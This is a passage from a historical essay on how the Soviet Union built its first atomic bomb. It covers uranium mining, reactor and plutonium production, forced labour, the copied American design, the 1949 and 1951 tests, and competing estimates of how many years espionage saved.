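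His claim could cover only known deposits. Before the war there was little reason to look for uranium, and the Soviet Union had hardly prospected for it. In August 1945 Soviet planners knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, from which they expected little. In 1946 they found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that once uranium became a priority, prospectors could find it in many kinds of rock. The Americans could carry off a stock of refined oxide, but they could not stop the Soviet Union from mining ore in territory its army occupied.

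Shamberg gives the yearly output in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, here rounded to the nearest ton of uranium:

| Year | Eastern Europe | Central Asia |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 60 | no figure |
| 1947 | 209 | 66 |
| 1948 | 447 | 136 |
| 1949 | 979 | 200 |
| 1950 | 1,623 | 258 |

Up to the end of 1949, about four-fifths of this uranium came from Eastern Europe. The Central Asian ore was very poor. In 1947 the combine there processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium, or roughly 2,700 tons of ore per ton of uranium. A private company would have had little reason to mine such ore, but the Soviet state could ignore the price. The region's mines had 565 workers in April 1945, a month before the combine was founded. By the beginning of 1950 the combine employed more than 18,000 people. Colonel Chirkov, the combine's first director, recalled Stalin telling him that Kurchatov thought a bomb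 was realistic within about five years if he could get the uranium.

American analysts made the same mistake as Groves. In June 1947 they put Soviet reserves at 2,200 tons of uranium, in addition to about 500 tons of oxide already in hand, and concluded that January 1950 was the earliest possible date for a single bomb. By the end of 1950 the mines had produced nearly 4,000 tons. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt, who had worked in the section that produced the estimate, blamed the low figure on hubris.

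The claim that the German uranium saved a year is plausible for the experimental reactor, but losing that uranium might have delayed the bomb by only a few months. By the end of 1946 the East European mines had supplied about 60 tons, which factories still had to turn into metal. Without the German stock, the experimental reactor would probably have started well into 1947. But by the end of 1947 the mines had supplied some 335 tons, more than both reactors needed for their first loading, and the production reactor did not start until June 1948. The delay to the bomb could have been longer if a late experimental reactor had also held up the design of the production reactor.

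After that, newly mined uranium mattered more than the uranium in the barrels, because a production reactor needs fresh uranium every few months. By the early 1950s the first one was using about 340 tons a year, according to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011).

### Uranium metal at Elektrostal

The next obstacle was turning the oxide into very pure metal. A Moscow institute had produced the first Soviet ingot only in late 1944, and it weighed just over a kilogram. Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the Auer company, knew how to make the metal in quantity. He had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping that British or American troops would get there first. In mid-May 1945 two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms found him and invited him to Berlin for "a few days" of discussions, and he ended up staying in the Soviet Union for ten years.

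Riehl's group set up production in a former munitions plant at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, with equipment stripped from the Auer company. When a large vacuum oven failed to arrive, Riehl complained to Avraamy Zavenyagin, Beria's deputy. Zavenyagin learned by telephone that someone had sent it to Siberia by mistake, and a cargo plane brought it back within two days. On another visit, Zavenyagin asked the workmen where each piece of equipment had come from, and they answered Germany each time.

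The group began with its wartime methods and improved them with help from several sources. Riehl read about a much faster way of purifying uranium in the Russian translation of the Smyth Report, and two of his chemists had it ready to run by June 1946. Groves's censors had meant to leave out most of the chemistry, but what remained was enough for people this experienced. A Soviet scientist then suggested making the metal from a different uranium compound. Riehl assumed the idea came from spies, though other accounts trace it to experiments at a Moscow institute in 1944. A better furnace came from a Soviet factory.

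A later CIA assessment concluded that the Germans at Elektrostal had probably sped up the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months in 1946, which seems reasonable. Soviet veterans have boasted that their country solved the problem in six months, against 23 in the United States, but Riehl's team had already solved much of it in Germany during the war. As with the German uranium, the months saved on the metal may not have brought the bomb forward by as much.

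The process also required pure calcium metal, but the Soviet Union had no plant to make it. From November 1945 to September 1946, planes brought it from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the works told the Americans about the Soviet orders, and they soon learned that Moscow wanted 30 tons a month. The Americans had already restricted exports of vacuum pumps, which the Soviet programme also needed. In 1947 they stopped shipments of pumps and a special steel from western Germany to the Soviet zone. Lowenhaupt was unsure whether this slowed the programme at all, but thought it had forced industry in the Soviet bloc to make more kinds of equipment itself.

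The restrictions also had gaps. Lowenhaupt reported that a Soviet purchasing group in the United States bought about three million dollars' worth of goods that seemed to be meant for the atomic programme.

By the end of 1948 about 300 German specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union, but Riehl's group was the only one that contributed much to the first bomb. Most of the others worked on enriching uranium or producing heavy water. The physicist Manfred von Ardenne recalled that Beria told him to build the bomb itself. He feared that he would then never see Germany again, so he offered to work on enrichment instead. Conditions could be harsh. In 1948 two scientists at a reactor laboratory went on strike, and one of them, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, was sentenced to 25 years in labour camps and disappeared.

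### Graphite and the F-1 reactor

Kurchatov had to choose between graphite and heavy water to slow the neutrons in his reactors. Heavy-water reactors needed 10 to 15 times less uranium, which was scarce in the Soviet Union, and the physicist Abram Alikhanov argued for them. Kurchatov insisted on graphite. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that experiments and a survey of Soviet industry had shown that graphite reactors could produce plutonium a year sooner.

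Foreign information must have made it easier for Kurchatov to choose a graphite reactor over a heavy-water one. By July 1943 he had read 29 stolen American reports on graphite reactors, and the Smyth Report later confirmed that the Americans had used such reactors to make plutonium on an industrial scale. The German uranium also helped, and Kurchatov wrote that it had substantially changed the prospects for a graphite reactor. His choice looks right in hindsight, because Alikhanov's laboratory finished its first experimental heavy-water reactor only in April 1949.

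Kurchatov knew that graphite worked, but he still needed graphite that was pure enough, and the F-1 reactor alone required more than 400 tons. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to change its process and replace all its equipment before it could make any. It began production in August 1945.

From August to November 1946 Kurchatov's group stacked uranium and graphite into four trial assemblies, each larger than the last, measuring each one and then taking it apart. They did much of the preparatory work in a large army tent. The fifth assembly became the reactor. They laid its last layer at 2 p.m. on 25 December, and at 6 p.m. Kurchatov achieved the first chain reaction in the Soviet Union. The reactor ran for about four hours and produced only tens of watts. In documents the staff called it an "electrolyser" and called uranium "silicon". Stalin ordered that nobody abroad should learn of the success.

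The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet reactor, F-1, as an almost exact copy of an American one, while Kovalchuk and colleagues call it proof that Soviet science and industry were completely self-sufficient. The claim of self-sufficiency is hard to accept, since the uranium and calcium came from Germany and a German team had set up the metal production. But the trial assemblies count against the idea of a simple copy, because a reactor's behaviour depends on the purity of its own uranium and graphite, which Kurchatov's group had to measure for themselves.

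Mikhail Pervukhin, who monitored the project for the government, recalled that when F-1 started, everyone became confident they were on the right course, and that the work then went faster. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, but not that Soviet factories could make the materials for one. F-1 was a second demonstration, for the project's own staff, and it gave them plutonium samples to study and a place to test materials for a larger reactor.

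### The production reactor

F-1 could never have made enough plutonium for a bomb. Kurchatov had started work on a production reactor in the spring of 1945, and in March 1946, nine months before F-1 ran, he had the engineer Nikolai Dollezhal begin the detailed design. Starting so early would have been much riskier if Kurchatov had not known that large graphite reactors already worked in America. This is probably one of the clearest cases where knowing which method worked saved time, although it is impossible to say how much of his confidence came from the spies and how much from the Smyth Report.

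The government chose a lakeside site in the southern Urals that had plenty of cooling water and was far from any border. Plant No. 817, later known as Mayak, was to have a reactor, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium and a metal works. Boris Vannikov, the head of the First Main Directorate, and Kurchatov lived nearby for more than a year while the reactor was built and started up. It achieved a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and twelve days later reached its full design power of 100 megawatts, about two million times the output of F-1 on its first evening.

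Then the reactor began to break down. The aluminium tubes lining its channels and the casings around the uranium corroded, and the uranium swelled and cracked. Cooling water leaked into the graphite, and after each leak the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the operators shut the reactor down and replaced every tube. They restarted it on 26 March. Diakov estimates that the reactor produced 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948, when it ran for only half the year, and just 19 kilograms in the whole of 1949.

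Soviet planners had learned from the Smyth Report that fission products could poison a reactor and stop it. Diakov does not list poisoning among the early troubles, so the warning may have helped. But the operators had to deal with leaking tubes and swollen uranium by trial and error, at least in the first year. It took engineers until the end of the 1950s to find better alloys for the fuel and its casing and to improve checks on fuel quality.

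The shutdown probably delayed the bomb by less time than the reactor was stopped. Fuel stayed in the reactor for about 100 days and then in a cooling pool for another 30 to 40. The first batch would have been ready for processing around early November 1948, but the chemical plant did not open until 22 December. When the reactor stopped in January 1949, the plant still had fuel from 1948 to process.

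### Extracting the plutonium

The uranium that came out of the reactor contained only about one part plutonium in ten thousand. The chemists had to dissolve the uranium, remove the intensely radioactive fission products and recover the plutonium. Vitaly Khlopin's Radium Institute in Leningrad developed the method, drawing on more than twenty years of work with radioactive elements.

For most of that time the chemists had almost no plutonium to work with. In December 1947, a year after F-1 started, a Moscow laboratory gave Kurchatov a solution containing micrograms of it. Foreign help was probably weakest at this stage, since the Smyth Report and the known spies had revealed little about this chemistry.

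The chemical plant delivered its first plutonium solution to the metal works in February 1949. The metal works had just begun operating, and the metallurgist Andrei Bochvar and his colleagues were still developing its methods. In mid-April they produced their first piece of metal, which weighed 8.7 grams and went to Kurchatov's laboratory for study. They then had less than four months to make the parts for the bomb.

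### Why uranium enrichment fell behind

The Soviet Union was also building a gaseous diffusion plant at another site in the Urals to enrich uranium. According to Oleynikov, Soviet intelligence had obtained blueprints of the American plant at Oak Ridge. If documents had been enough to make an industrial process work, this one should have been the easiest to copy.

The plant started up in 1948 with more than 6,000 machines in 56 groups, which the gas had to pass through in sequence, but it produced almost no enriched uranium. The compressor bearings fitted so tightly that they failed when they warmed up. Moisture reacted with the uranium gas and turned it into a powder that stuck to the machines. With so many machines in sequence, small losses in each one could add up to nearly all the uranium before the gas reached the last group.

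That autumn the managers called in Gustav Hertz, a German Nobel laureate who had pioneered the diffusion method, and two of his colleagues. In Oleynikov's account they spent more than a month at the plant. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* says they looked around for a couple of days, admired the scale of the plant and were unable to help. Shamberg takes this version from Andronik Petrosyants, who later headed the Soviet state committee for atomic energy, so it may understate the German contribution.

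Beria then visited and gave the staff three months to fix the plant. He told them to "prepare rusks", meaning pack for prison. He also brought in leading chemists, whose remedies included new motors and a supply of dried air. Even then the uranium wasn't enriched enough for a bomb, and a second plant had to finish enriching it with a giant electromagnet. The first Soviet bomb to contain this uranium exploded in 1951.

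Beria's threats could make people work harder, but they did not help them find out why the gas was disappearing. The plutonium route also had serious breakdowns, but its engineers could stop a single reactor, replace the tubes and start again.

### Who did the work

Holloway gave the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History a rough breakdown of the more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet programme by 1951:

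- About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany.
- More than 100,000 prospected for uranium or mined it in the Soviet Union.
- More than 200,000 worked in construction.
- About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment and plutonium plants, and similar places.

The workforce had grown since the first test, but the proportions are still informative. At least five out of six people worked in mining, prospecting or construction.

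Beria controlled the prison camps as well as the atomic project, so he could move prisoners wherever the project was short of labour. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building Plant No. 817 in 1947 and 1948. Another 7,000 prisoners helped build the diffusion plant. Workers there lived in wooden barracks that held about 150 men each. At first they did everything by hand, because most of the construction machinery did not arrive until 1948 and 1949. A prisoner who exceeded his daily quota by enough could have that day counted as three days of his sentence.

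The cost is hard to express in money because the project used forced labour and the state budget hid the spending. Stalin had told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods, but the historian Kate Brown finds that managers at the plutonium plant saved money on training, buildings, worker safety and radiation monitoring while they rushed to produce the first bomb cores. Security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and procedures but did not tell them how dangerous the radioactive materials were.

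The plant's official history records three accidents in four decades, but Brown concludes that accidents occurred from the first day. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into nearby waters from 1948 into the 1960s, according to NTI's *Mayak Production Association*.

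## Copying the American design, and the tests of 1949 and 1951

While builders in the Urals worked on the plutonium plant, a separate organisation began designing the bomb. On 9 April 1946 the Soviet government turned one section of Laboratory No. 2 into a design bureau called KB-11, with Khariton as chief designer and Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister of transport machine building, as head. The government also assigned most of Semenov's Institute of Chemical Physics to calculations for the bomb. The order refers to the bomb as a "jet engine" (Wilson Center, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11*, 1946).

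KB-11 took over a munitions plant at Sarov, a small town known for its monastery. Shamberg writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Stalin wanted the bureau near Moscow but no closer than 400 kilometres. Sarov soon disappeared from Soviet maps, and in 1947 a fence and military guards closed it off.

### Two bombs and their deadlines

On 21 June 1946 Stalin signed a second order, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (Wilson Center, 1946), for KB-11 to build two kinds of bomb. RDS-1 was to be the counterpart of the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki, and RDS-2 the counterpart of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The initials stood for "jet engine S" in Russian, and according to Khariton, one of Beria's generals meant the S to stand for Stalin.

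The schedule was tight. Khariton had ten days to write the technical specification, a year to design the main parts and 18 months to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing. He signed the specification on time, on 1 July, although Chernyshev (2025), who works at the laboratory that grew out of KB-11, notes that it was very general. The work then fell far behind the later deadlines.

| Bomb | Deadline set in June 1946 | Deadline set in February 1948 | What happened |
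|---|---|---|---|
| RDS-1 (plutonium) | 1 January 1948 | 1 March 1949 | Tested on 29 August 1949 |
| RDS-2 (uranium, as first planned) | 1 June 1948 | 1 December 1949 | Never tested |

When the government set the new dates in February 1948, it admitted that KB-11 had not finished the main components on time and blamed the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. The plutonium was also late. The production reactor started in June 1948, five months after the original deadline for testing the bomb, and the metal works had produced no plutonium metal by the second deadline, in March 1949. KB-11 could not have met either date, however good its information about the American bomb.

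Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov write in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the planned uranium bomb passed a design check, but KB-11 never tested it. Enriched uranium arrived so late that KB-11 presumably had better uses for it.

The project was well funded. The June order let the builders at Sarov start without approved plans or cost estimates. It raised salaries by 75 to 100% and provided three meals a day while the country still had ration cards. KB-11 also got up to 5,000 technical books and $5,000 for foreign books and journals. Good machine tools were harder to find, and the government asked the foreign trade ministry to look into obtaining a single precision drilling machine.

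Scientists were even scarcer. The first laboratories were due to start work between September and December 1946, but Shamberg dates their opening to the spring of 1947. That year KB-11 employed 1,285 people, of whom only 36 were researchers and 86 were engineers or technicians. Chernyshev estimates that about 140 physicists nationwide were working on nuclear problems at the end of 1945.

### Why the designers copied

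Goncharov and his co-authors write that the project's leaders decided in 1946 to copy the American bombs as closely as possible. Khariton defended the decision in 1992, when he first admitted publicly that RDS-1 was a replica. He said any other course would have been unacceptable because time mattered most and whoever has atomic weapons "dictates political conditions". He and Smirnov later called the alternative "simply flippant", given the tension with the United States and the scientists' responsibility for the first test.

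The argument for copying the American design is strong. A new design might have failed, which would have prolonged the American monopoly that Stalin feared and used up plutonium that had taken months to produce. The American design had already worked twice. Shamberg adds that Stalin and his aides did not believe Soviet scientists could create an original design, and wanted them to use the American one.

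The designers also had reason to fear for their lives. Khariton and Smirnov repeat a story from veterans of the project that Beria kept a list of its participants, grouped by importance. If the test succeeded, the top group would receive the highest civilian decoration, the next the Order of Lenin, and so on. If it failed, Beria would have the first group shot and send the second to prison for 25 years, with shorter sentences for the rest. Peierls, in his review for The New York Review of Books, mentions a list of scientists but says only that Stalin and Beria meant to arrest them.

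The list may be partly legend, since the story rests on overheard conversations and is suspiciously neat. Stalin had also been fairly patient about delays. The 1945 plan called for a test in 1947, and Chernyshev reports that the leaders moved the date without punishing anyone harshly. But a bomb that failed in front of Beria would have been much worse than a late one, and Beria did threaten the staff of the uranium plant with prison. The designers evidently took such stories seriously, and that is enough to explain why they preferred a design that had already worked.

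### Kapitsa's objection

Before KB-11 existed, Kapitsa had argued against following the Americans. His letter to Stalin of 25 November 1945, best known for attacking Beria as a conductor who did not understand the score, also criticised the plan itself. Holloway writes in The New York Review of Books that Kapitsa thought the project was merely following the American path and should give more thought to finding a cheaper and quicker one.

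Kozhevnikov (2019; also spelled Kojevnikov), the historian who interviewed Terletsky, prints longer extracts. Kapitsa wanted a two-year plan for building the factories, with research continuing alongside. He compared the project to a battle, which needs a single plan and a single general, and said it would be won by concentrating everything "in one chosen direction". Kurchatov was doing nearly the opposite, developing graphite and heavy-water reactors and several ways of separating uranium at the same time.

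Beria spread the rumour that Kapitsa did not want to work on the bomb, and some people in the West later took this for a moral stand. Holloway finds no support for that in the letters. Physics Today (1990) also concludes that Kapitsa was not a pacifist, but had little confidence in the project and had quarrelled with Beria. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa hoped to run the project himself. In the letter, Kapitsa proposed choosing leaders for what they had accomplished rather than what they promised. People often complained that Kurchatov lacked such accomplishments, and few had considered him a top physicist before his appointment.

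Kapitsa was partly right about the waste, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on enriching uranium and got nothing from it in time for the first bomb. But in 1945 nobody could be sure that plutonium would be ready first, and the other routes were kept going in case it failed. The extracts do not describe the cheaper route he had in mind. His appeal to economy was also unlikely to persuade Stalin, who two months later told Kurchatov not to look for the cheapest paths and questioned whether Kapitsa's work was useful.

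Stalin released Kapitsa from the project in December 1945. Beria then asked for permission to arrest him, and Holloway quotes Stalin's answer: "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." In August 1946, after a commission had condemned his method of producing oxygen, Kapitsa lost his institute, and he did not become its director again until 1955. Khariton was just setting up KB-11 when Kapitsa was dismissed, and the dismissal is unlikely to have encouraged him to propose a bolder design.

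### Checking the stolen design

KB-11 still had to do most of the research even though it was copying the American design, partly because the designers could not assume that Fuchs's description was genuine. Kurchatov had worried from the start that the intelligence might be fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. Genuine intelligence could also contain American mistakes. Peierls, drawing on Holloway's research, notes that Fuchs reported on a Los Alamos meeting about the hydrogen bomb, and that the ideas put forward there turned out to be misleading.

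Khariton and Smirnov say that the decision to copy came after specialists at Sarov had established, through extensive experiments and calculations, that the information was authentic. But the government ordered counterparts of the American bombs in June 1946, when KB-11 had no working laboratories, so the leaders must have committed themselves to copying before most of the checking was done. They could still have changed their minds if the results had been bad.

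The checking required much new physics. KB-11 studied how explosions travel through different substances, how metals behave under very high pressure, and how much energy the bomb would release. According to Chernyshev, the designers worked with small models and then full-size mock-ups, and set off more than 100 tons of explosives.

Shamberg writes that the intelligence described the nuclear charge but not how to detonate it. But Moscow had praised Fuchs's information on the explosive method in April 1945, so the designers probably lacked the working equipment rather than the principle.

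Soviet factories then had to learn to make every component. The June 1946 order gave work to seven organisations. Some of the first tasks were due by October 1946, before KB-11's laboratories had opened. The decree of February 1948 named thirteen plants and design institutes.

The stolen design let the Soviet Union start many jobs at once, which was one of its clearest benefits. Goncharov and his co-authors say that the country could work in parallel, and set such short deadlines, because it had information about the American bombs. Without knowing what a bomb consisted of, the government could hardly have ordered the parts from separate factories before anyone had designed the whole. The design also saved Khariton's team from exploring a range of alternatives, but the team still had to prove that it would work when Soviet factories made it.

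### Was the design or the plutonium ready first?

The stolen design could have brought the test forward only if the design work would otherwise have delayed it. Shamberg reports that in July 1948 KB-11 worked out how much plutonium the bomb needed, and that it had solved all the design problems by January 1949. The first plutonium metal came in mid-April, and the plutonium parts for the bomb were ready in early August. Going by these dates, the design was finished about seven months before the plutonium parts were.

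That probably overstates the gap, because KB-11 spent January to August 1949 on extensive tests. If it needed all that time, the bomb and the plutonium were ready almost together. If KB-11 was partly filling time until the plutonium arrived, the design work could have finished somewhat later without delaying anything. Some measurements also had to wait for the plutonium.

Let s be the number of months by which the design could have slipped without delaying the test, and d the extra months the designers would have needed without the stolen design. Then

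delay to the test = d − s, or zero if d is smaller than s.

The designers had somewhere between zero and seven months to spare before they would have delayed the test. Another six months of design work might not have delayed it at all, but another year would have delayed it by 5 to 12 months.

The calculation assumes that Beria would have left the design team as it was. If the team had become the main obstacle, he would surely have tried to enlarge it, but the shortage of physicists would have limited the benefit.

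### The test of 29 August 1949

The test site lay on a waterless plain about 170 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk. Workers built it in two years, starting in 1947. They laid out a circular field with a radius of 10 kilometres around a metal tower, and built houses, a railway bridge and an imitation underground railway on it. They also placed 53 aircraft, 25 tanks and self-propelled guns, and more than 1,500 animals there to find out what the explosion would do to them.

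Beria arrived on 26 August. The team finished assembling the bomb at 3 a.m. on the 29th and exploded it on the tower at 7. In Shamberg's account, Beria embraced Kurchatov and told him it would have been a great misfortune if the bomb had not worked. He then telephoned Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist whom the Americans had invited to watch their tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946. Beria wanted to know whether the explosion looked like the American ones and whether Kurchatov was bluffing. He called Stalin only after Meshcheryakov had reassured him.

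Shamberg takes these conversations from two popular Russian books of the 1990s, so the wording is doubtful. If the story is broadly true, Beria did not trust his own scientists even after seeing the explosion, and needed someone who had seen an American bomb to confirm the result.

The next day Beria and Kurchatov reported to Stalin that the explosion had been equivalent to at least 10,000 tons of TNT. Peierls gives 20,000 tons, and the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* about 22,000. The first report gave a minimum based on preliminary data, so it is consistent with both figures. On 3 September, five days after the test, an American weather plane off the coast of Siberia collected radioactive debris from the explosion.

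In October the government made 33 of the project's leading participants Heroes of Socialist Labour. Khariton received a million rubles, a car, a house in town and another in the country. His children gained the right to study at any Soviet institution. This mattered a great deal to the project's Jewish scientists, because universities were turning away most Jewish applicants.

### The Soviet team's own design

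KB-11 made the first production copies of RDS-1 in 1950, but it took them apart and stored them at Sarov instead of delivering them to the armed forces. By then its designers had a better design of their own, which they had begun experiments on in the spring of 1948. In 1949 Zeldovich and three colleagues, including Lev Altshuler, reported that calculations and experiments showed it was better than the American one. KB-11 tested it in 1951, in the second Soviet atomic test. The new bomb was about half as heavy as the copy and twice as powerful, according to Khariton and Smirnov.

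This bomb is also called RDS-2, a label that in 1946 had meant the uranium bomb modelled on the Hiroshima bomb. Goncharov and his co-authors explain that KB-11 reused the label for its improved plutonium bomb. Chernyshev identifies the first bomb with enriched uranium as RDS-3, which KB-11 also tested in 1951. Shamberg says that the RDS-2 tested that year contained enriched uranium, but he seems to have confused it with RDS-3.

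*The Khariton version* answers the KGB's claim to the credit, so Khariton and Smirnov had a reason to stress how good their own bomb was. Their comparison is still believable. Shamberg separately puts the yield of RDS-2 at 38,000 tons of TNT, almost twice the usual figure for RDS-1.

They also said that the decision to copy had forced KB-11 to slow down work on the better design. Copying therefore brought the first test forward but delayed the more useful weapon.

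The 1951 test proves that Soviet physicists could improve on the American bomb they had copied, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have built their first bomb as quickly without help. When they began their own experiments in 1948, they had known for three years that a plutonium bomb needed implosion, and they had a working example to study. By 1951 they also had trained staff, experienced suppliers and the results of a full test, all partly as a result of making the copy.

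The dates still allow a rough estimate. The Soviet design took about three years from the first experiments to a test. If KB-11 had started on it when its laboratories opened in the spring of 1947 and had taken equally long, the first test would have come in 1950, perhaps a year later than it did. The designers might have worked faster if they had not been building RDS-1 at the same time, but they would also have lacked what they learned from it. Some of the three years may have been spent waiting for plutonium.

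Even this estimate assumes that they still had the spies' warning that the simpler kind of bomb would not work with plutonium.

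## How many years did espionage save?

Nearly all estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between six months and two years, but the reasoning behind them varies more than the figures do. Some estimates cover only Fuchs's contribution, while others cover that of every spy in the West. Most were given without a method, and several of the people who made them had a reputation to protect.

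Any estimate of how many years espionage saved implies a date when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without it. American forecasts made before August 1949 look like a good source of such dates, because they did not explicitly allow for spies. Even Groves, who knew the most about Soviet spying, seems not to have considered it, according to Gordin.

### What the forecasters expected

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
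|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| US intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves gave three forecasts in three months. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives it would take 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that a secret Soviet project would need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". He pointed to the ruined Soviet economy and had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists. A long forecast also reflected well on his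 secrecy and his uranium purchases.

The armed services had their own interests. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured early dates for a Soviet bomb, while the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, preferred late ones. Many forecasters were also vague. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that Russia could "work out this atom science" in perhaps two years, which could mean building a bomb or only understanding the physics.

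Several physicists came much closer. Bethe and Seitz considered what a country would need to build a bomb, including motive, scientific talent and uranium, and estimated that it would take five years. Peierls later explained in The New York Review of Books that many scientists knew better than the soldiers and politicians because they had met Soviet colleagues before the purges cut off contact. But other physicists expected it to take much longer. Compton, who had directed the Chicago reactor laboratory, said he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that it would not have one "for a long time to come", and admitted in 1954 that this had been a bad guess.

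Intelligence analysts left the fullest record of how they made their forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these forecasts from a single paragraph of October 1946, written in an office that became part of the CIA the next year. The analysts called it "educated guesswork". Their later forecasts were more precise but less accurate. In December 1947 they were almost certain that the Soviet Union could not produce a bomb before 1951, and on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, they repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. British intelligence came closer, forecasting January 1951. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that foreign agencies expected no Soviet bomb before 1955, but neither the CIA's forecast nor the British one was that late.

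The CIA's mid-1953 estimate was almost four years later than the real test, and most of that error seems to have come from a low estimate of Soviet uranium and a belief that export controls were holding the programme back, rather than from espionage. A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained that the uranium figures had rested entirely on "geologic reasoning" from pre-war data.

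In one calculation, on 1 June 1947, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union could have at most a small reactor like the one Fermi started in December 1942, and that it would proceed from there at the American pace. This gave January 1950, 31 months later, as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But Kurchatov's first reactor had already started on 25 December 1946. If the analysts had known this, the same method would have given early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test.

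The Americans built their bomb without stolen secrets, and the Soviets came close to matching their timetable but did not beat it. Even allowing for Soviet poverty, this counts against the claim that espionage saved many years.

The physicists' date of 1951 is a better guide to what would have happened without espionage. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz assumed a country that knew a bomb was possible and could read the Smyth Report, but they did not allow for spies. By their estimate, the bomb would have come roughly one and a half to two years later than it did. But Gordin thinks they were right partly for the wrong reasons, because nobody had anticipated how hard Stalin would drive the whole economy to overcome the obstacles Groves had foreseen.

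### Gordon Dean and the Joint Committee

In a magazine interview in November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work on the bomb by one to two years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), which reported the interview, gives no method for the estimate. Dean added that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it".

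Dean's judgement deserves some weight because he could read secret assessments. But he was also responsible for guarding the remaining secrets. A high estimate of the years espionage saved supported his warning that the greatest danger came from people who understood the whole bomb, rather than from the thousands who knew what it looked like.

Five months later the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) gave both an estimate and an argument for it. The committee's staff concluded that four men had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. They were Fuchs, Greenglass, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. May, a British physicist on the wartime project in Canada, had visited the Chicago reactor laboratory three times. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium, and he confessed to writing a general report on what he knew.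 Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who had also worked in Canada, disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950.

The staff estimated that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. The Americans had built three kinds of plant for separating uranium because they did not know which process would work best. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion, the process they kept.

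The comparison is sensible, because the staff knew where the American project had lost time, but it fits the Soviet Union badly. The Americans had plenty of uranium and industry in 1942, so knowledge was a larger part of what they lacked. Diffusion is also a poor example, since Soviet engineers could not make their diffusion plant work in time for the first bomb. And the staff were estimating the progress of the whole programme up to 1951, including its stockpile, rather than the date of the first test.

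The committee's list of spies is also a problem. It included Pontecorvo because his defection gave Moscow everything he knew, but he fled a year after the first Soviet test in 1949, and the committee did not know whether he had passed on anything before then. It left out Hall, whose reports on implosion reached Moscow in time to help.

The committee could call the damage severe without blaming itself because, according to the foreword to its report, no spies were known to have breached American defences since Congress created the committee and the Atomic Energy Commission in mid-1946. But the staff could have exaggerated more than they did. They wrote that the Soviet Union could have broken the American monopoly unaided, and they recognised that Fuchs knew far less about reactors than about bombs and uranium.

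### The quarrel over credit in the 1990s

The Soviet authorities maintained that their scientists had built the bomb without any stolen information. After the Soviet Union collapsed, intelligence veterans could give their own account, and some exaggerated, claiming, as *Soviet scientists speak out* puts it, that espionage rather than science had produced the bomb.

The intelligence veterans had an advantage because they published first. The Russian journal that printed Terletsky's account of his visit to Bohr noted in its introduction that the foreign intelligence service had already released documents about its own contribution. The papers of everyone else, from physicists and engineers to guards and prisoners, were still in secret archives. A reader in the early 1990s could therefore see what had arrived from abroad but very little of what Soviet scientists had done with it.

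Some veterans also hinted at other spies, but no one could verify these claims. KGB sources told Sergei Leskov, an editor at the newspaper Izvestia, that ten agents of Fuchs's calibre had worked in the West, and that their names would not come out before the twenty-first century. Anatoly Yatskov, who had run agents in New York, said the FBI had uncovered perhaps less than half of his network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) repeats both claims and also treats the probably fictitious spy "Perseus" as real.

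In the same newsletter, Jeremy Stone writes that the Western spies together may have saved the Soviet Union about two years, "according to some estimates", but he does not say whose estimates they are. His subject was the morals of atomic scientists, and he did not need to settle the timing.

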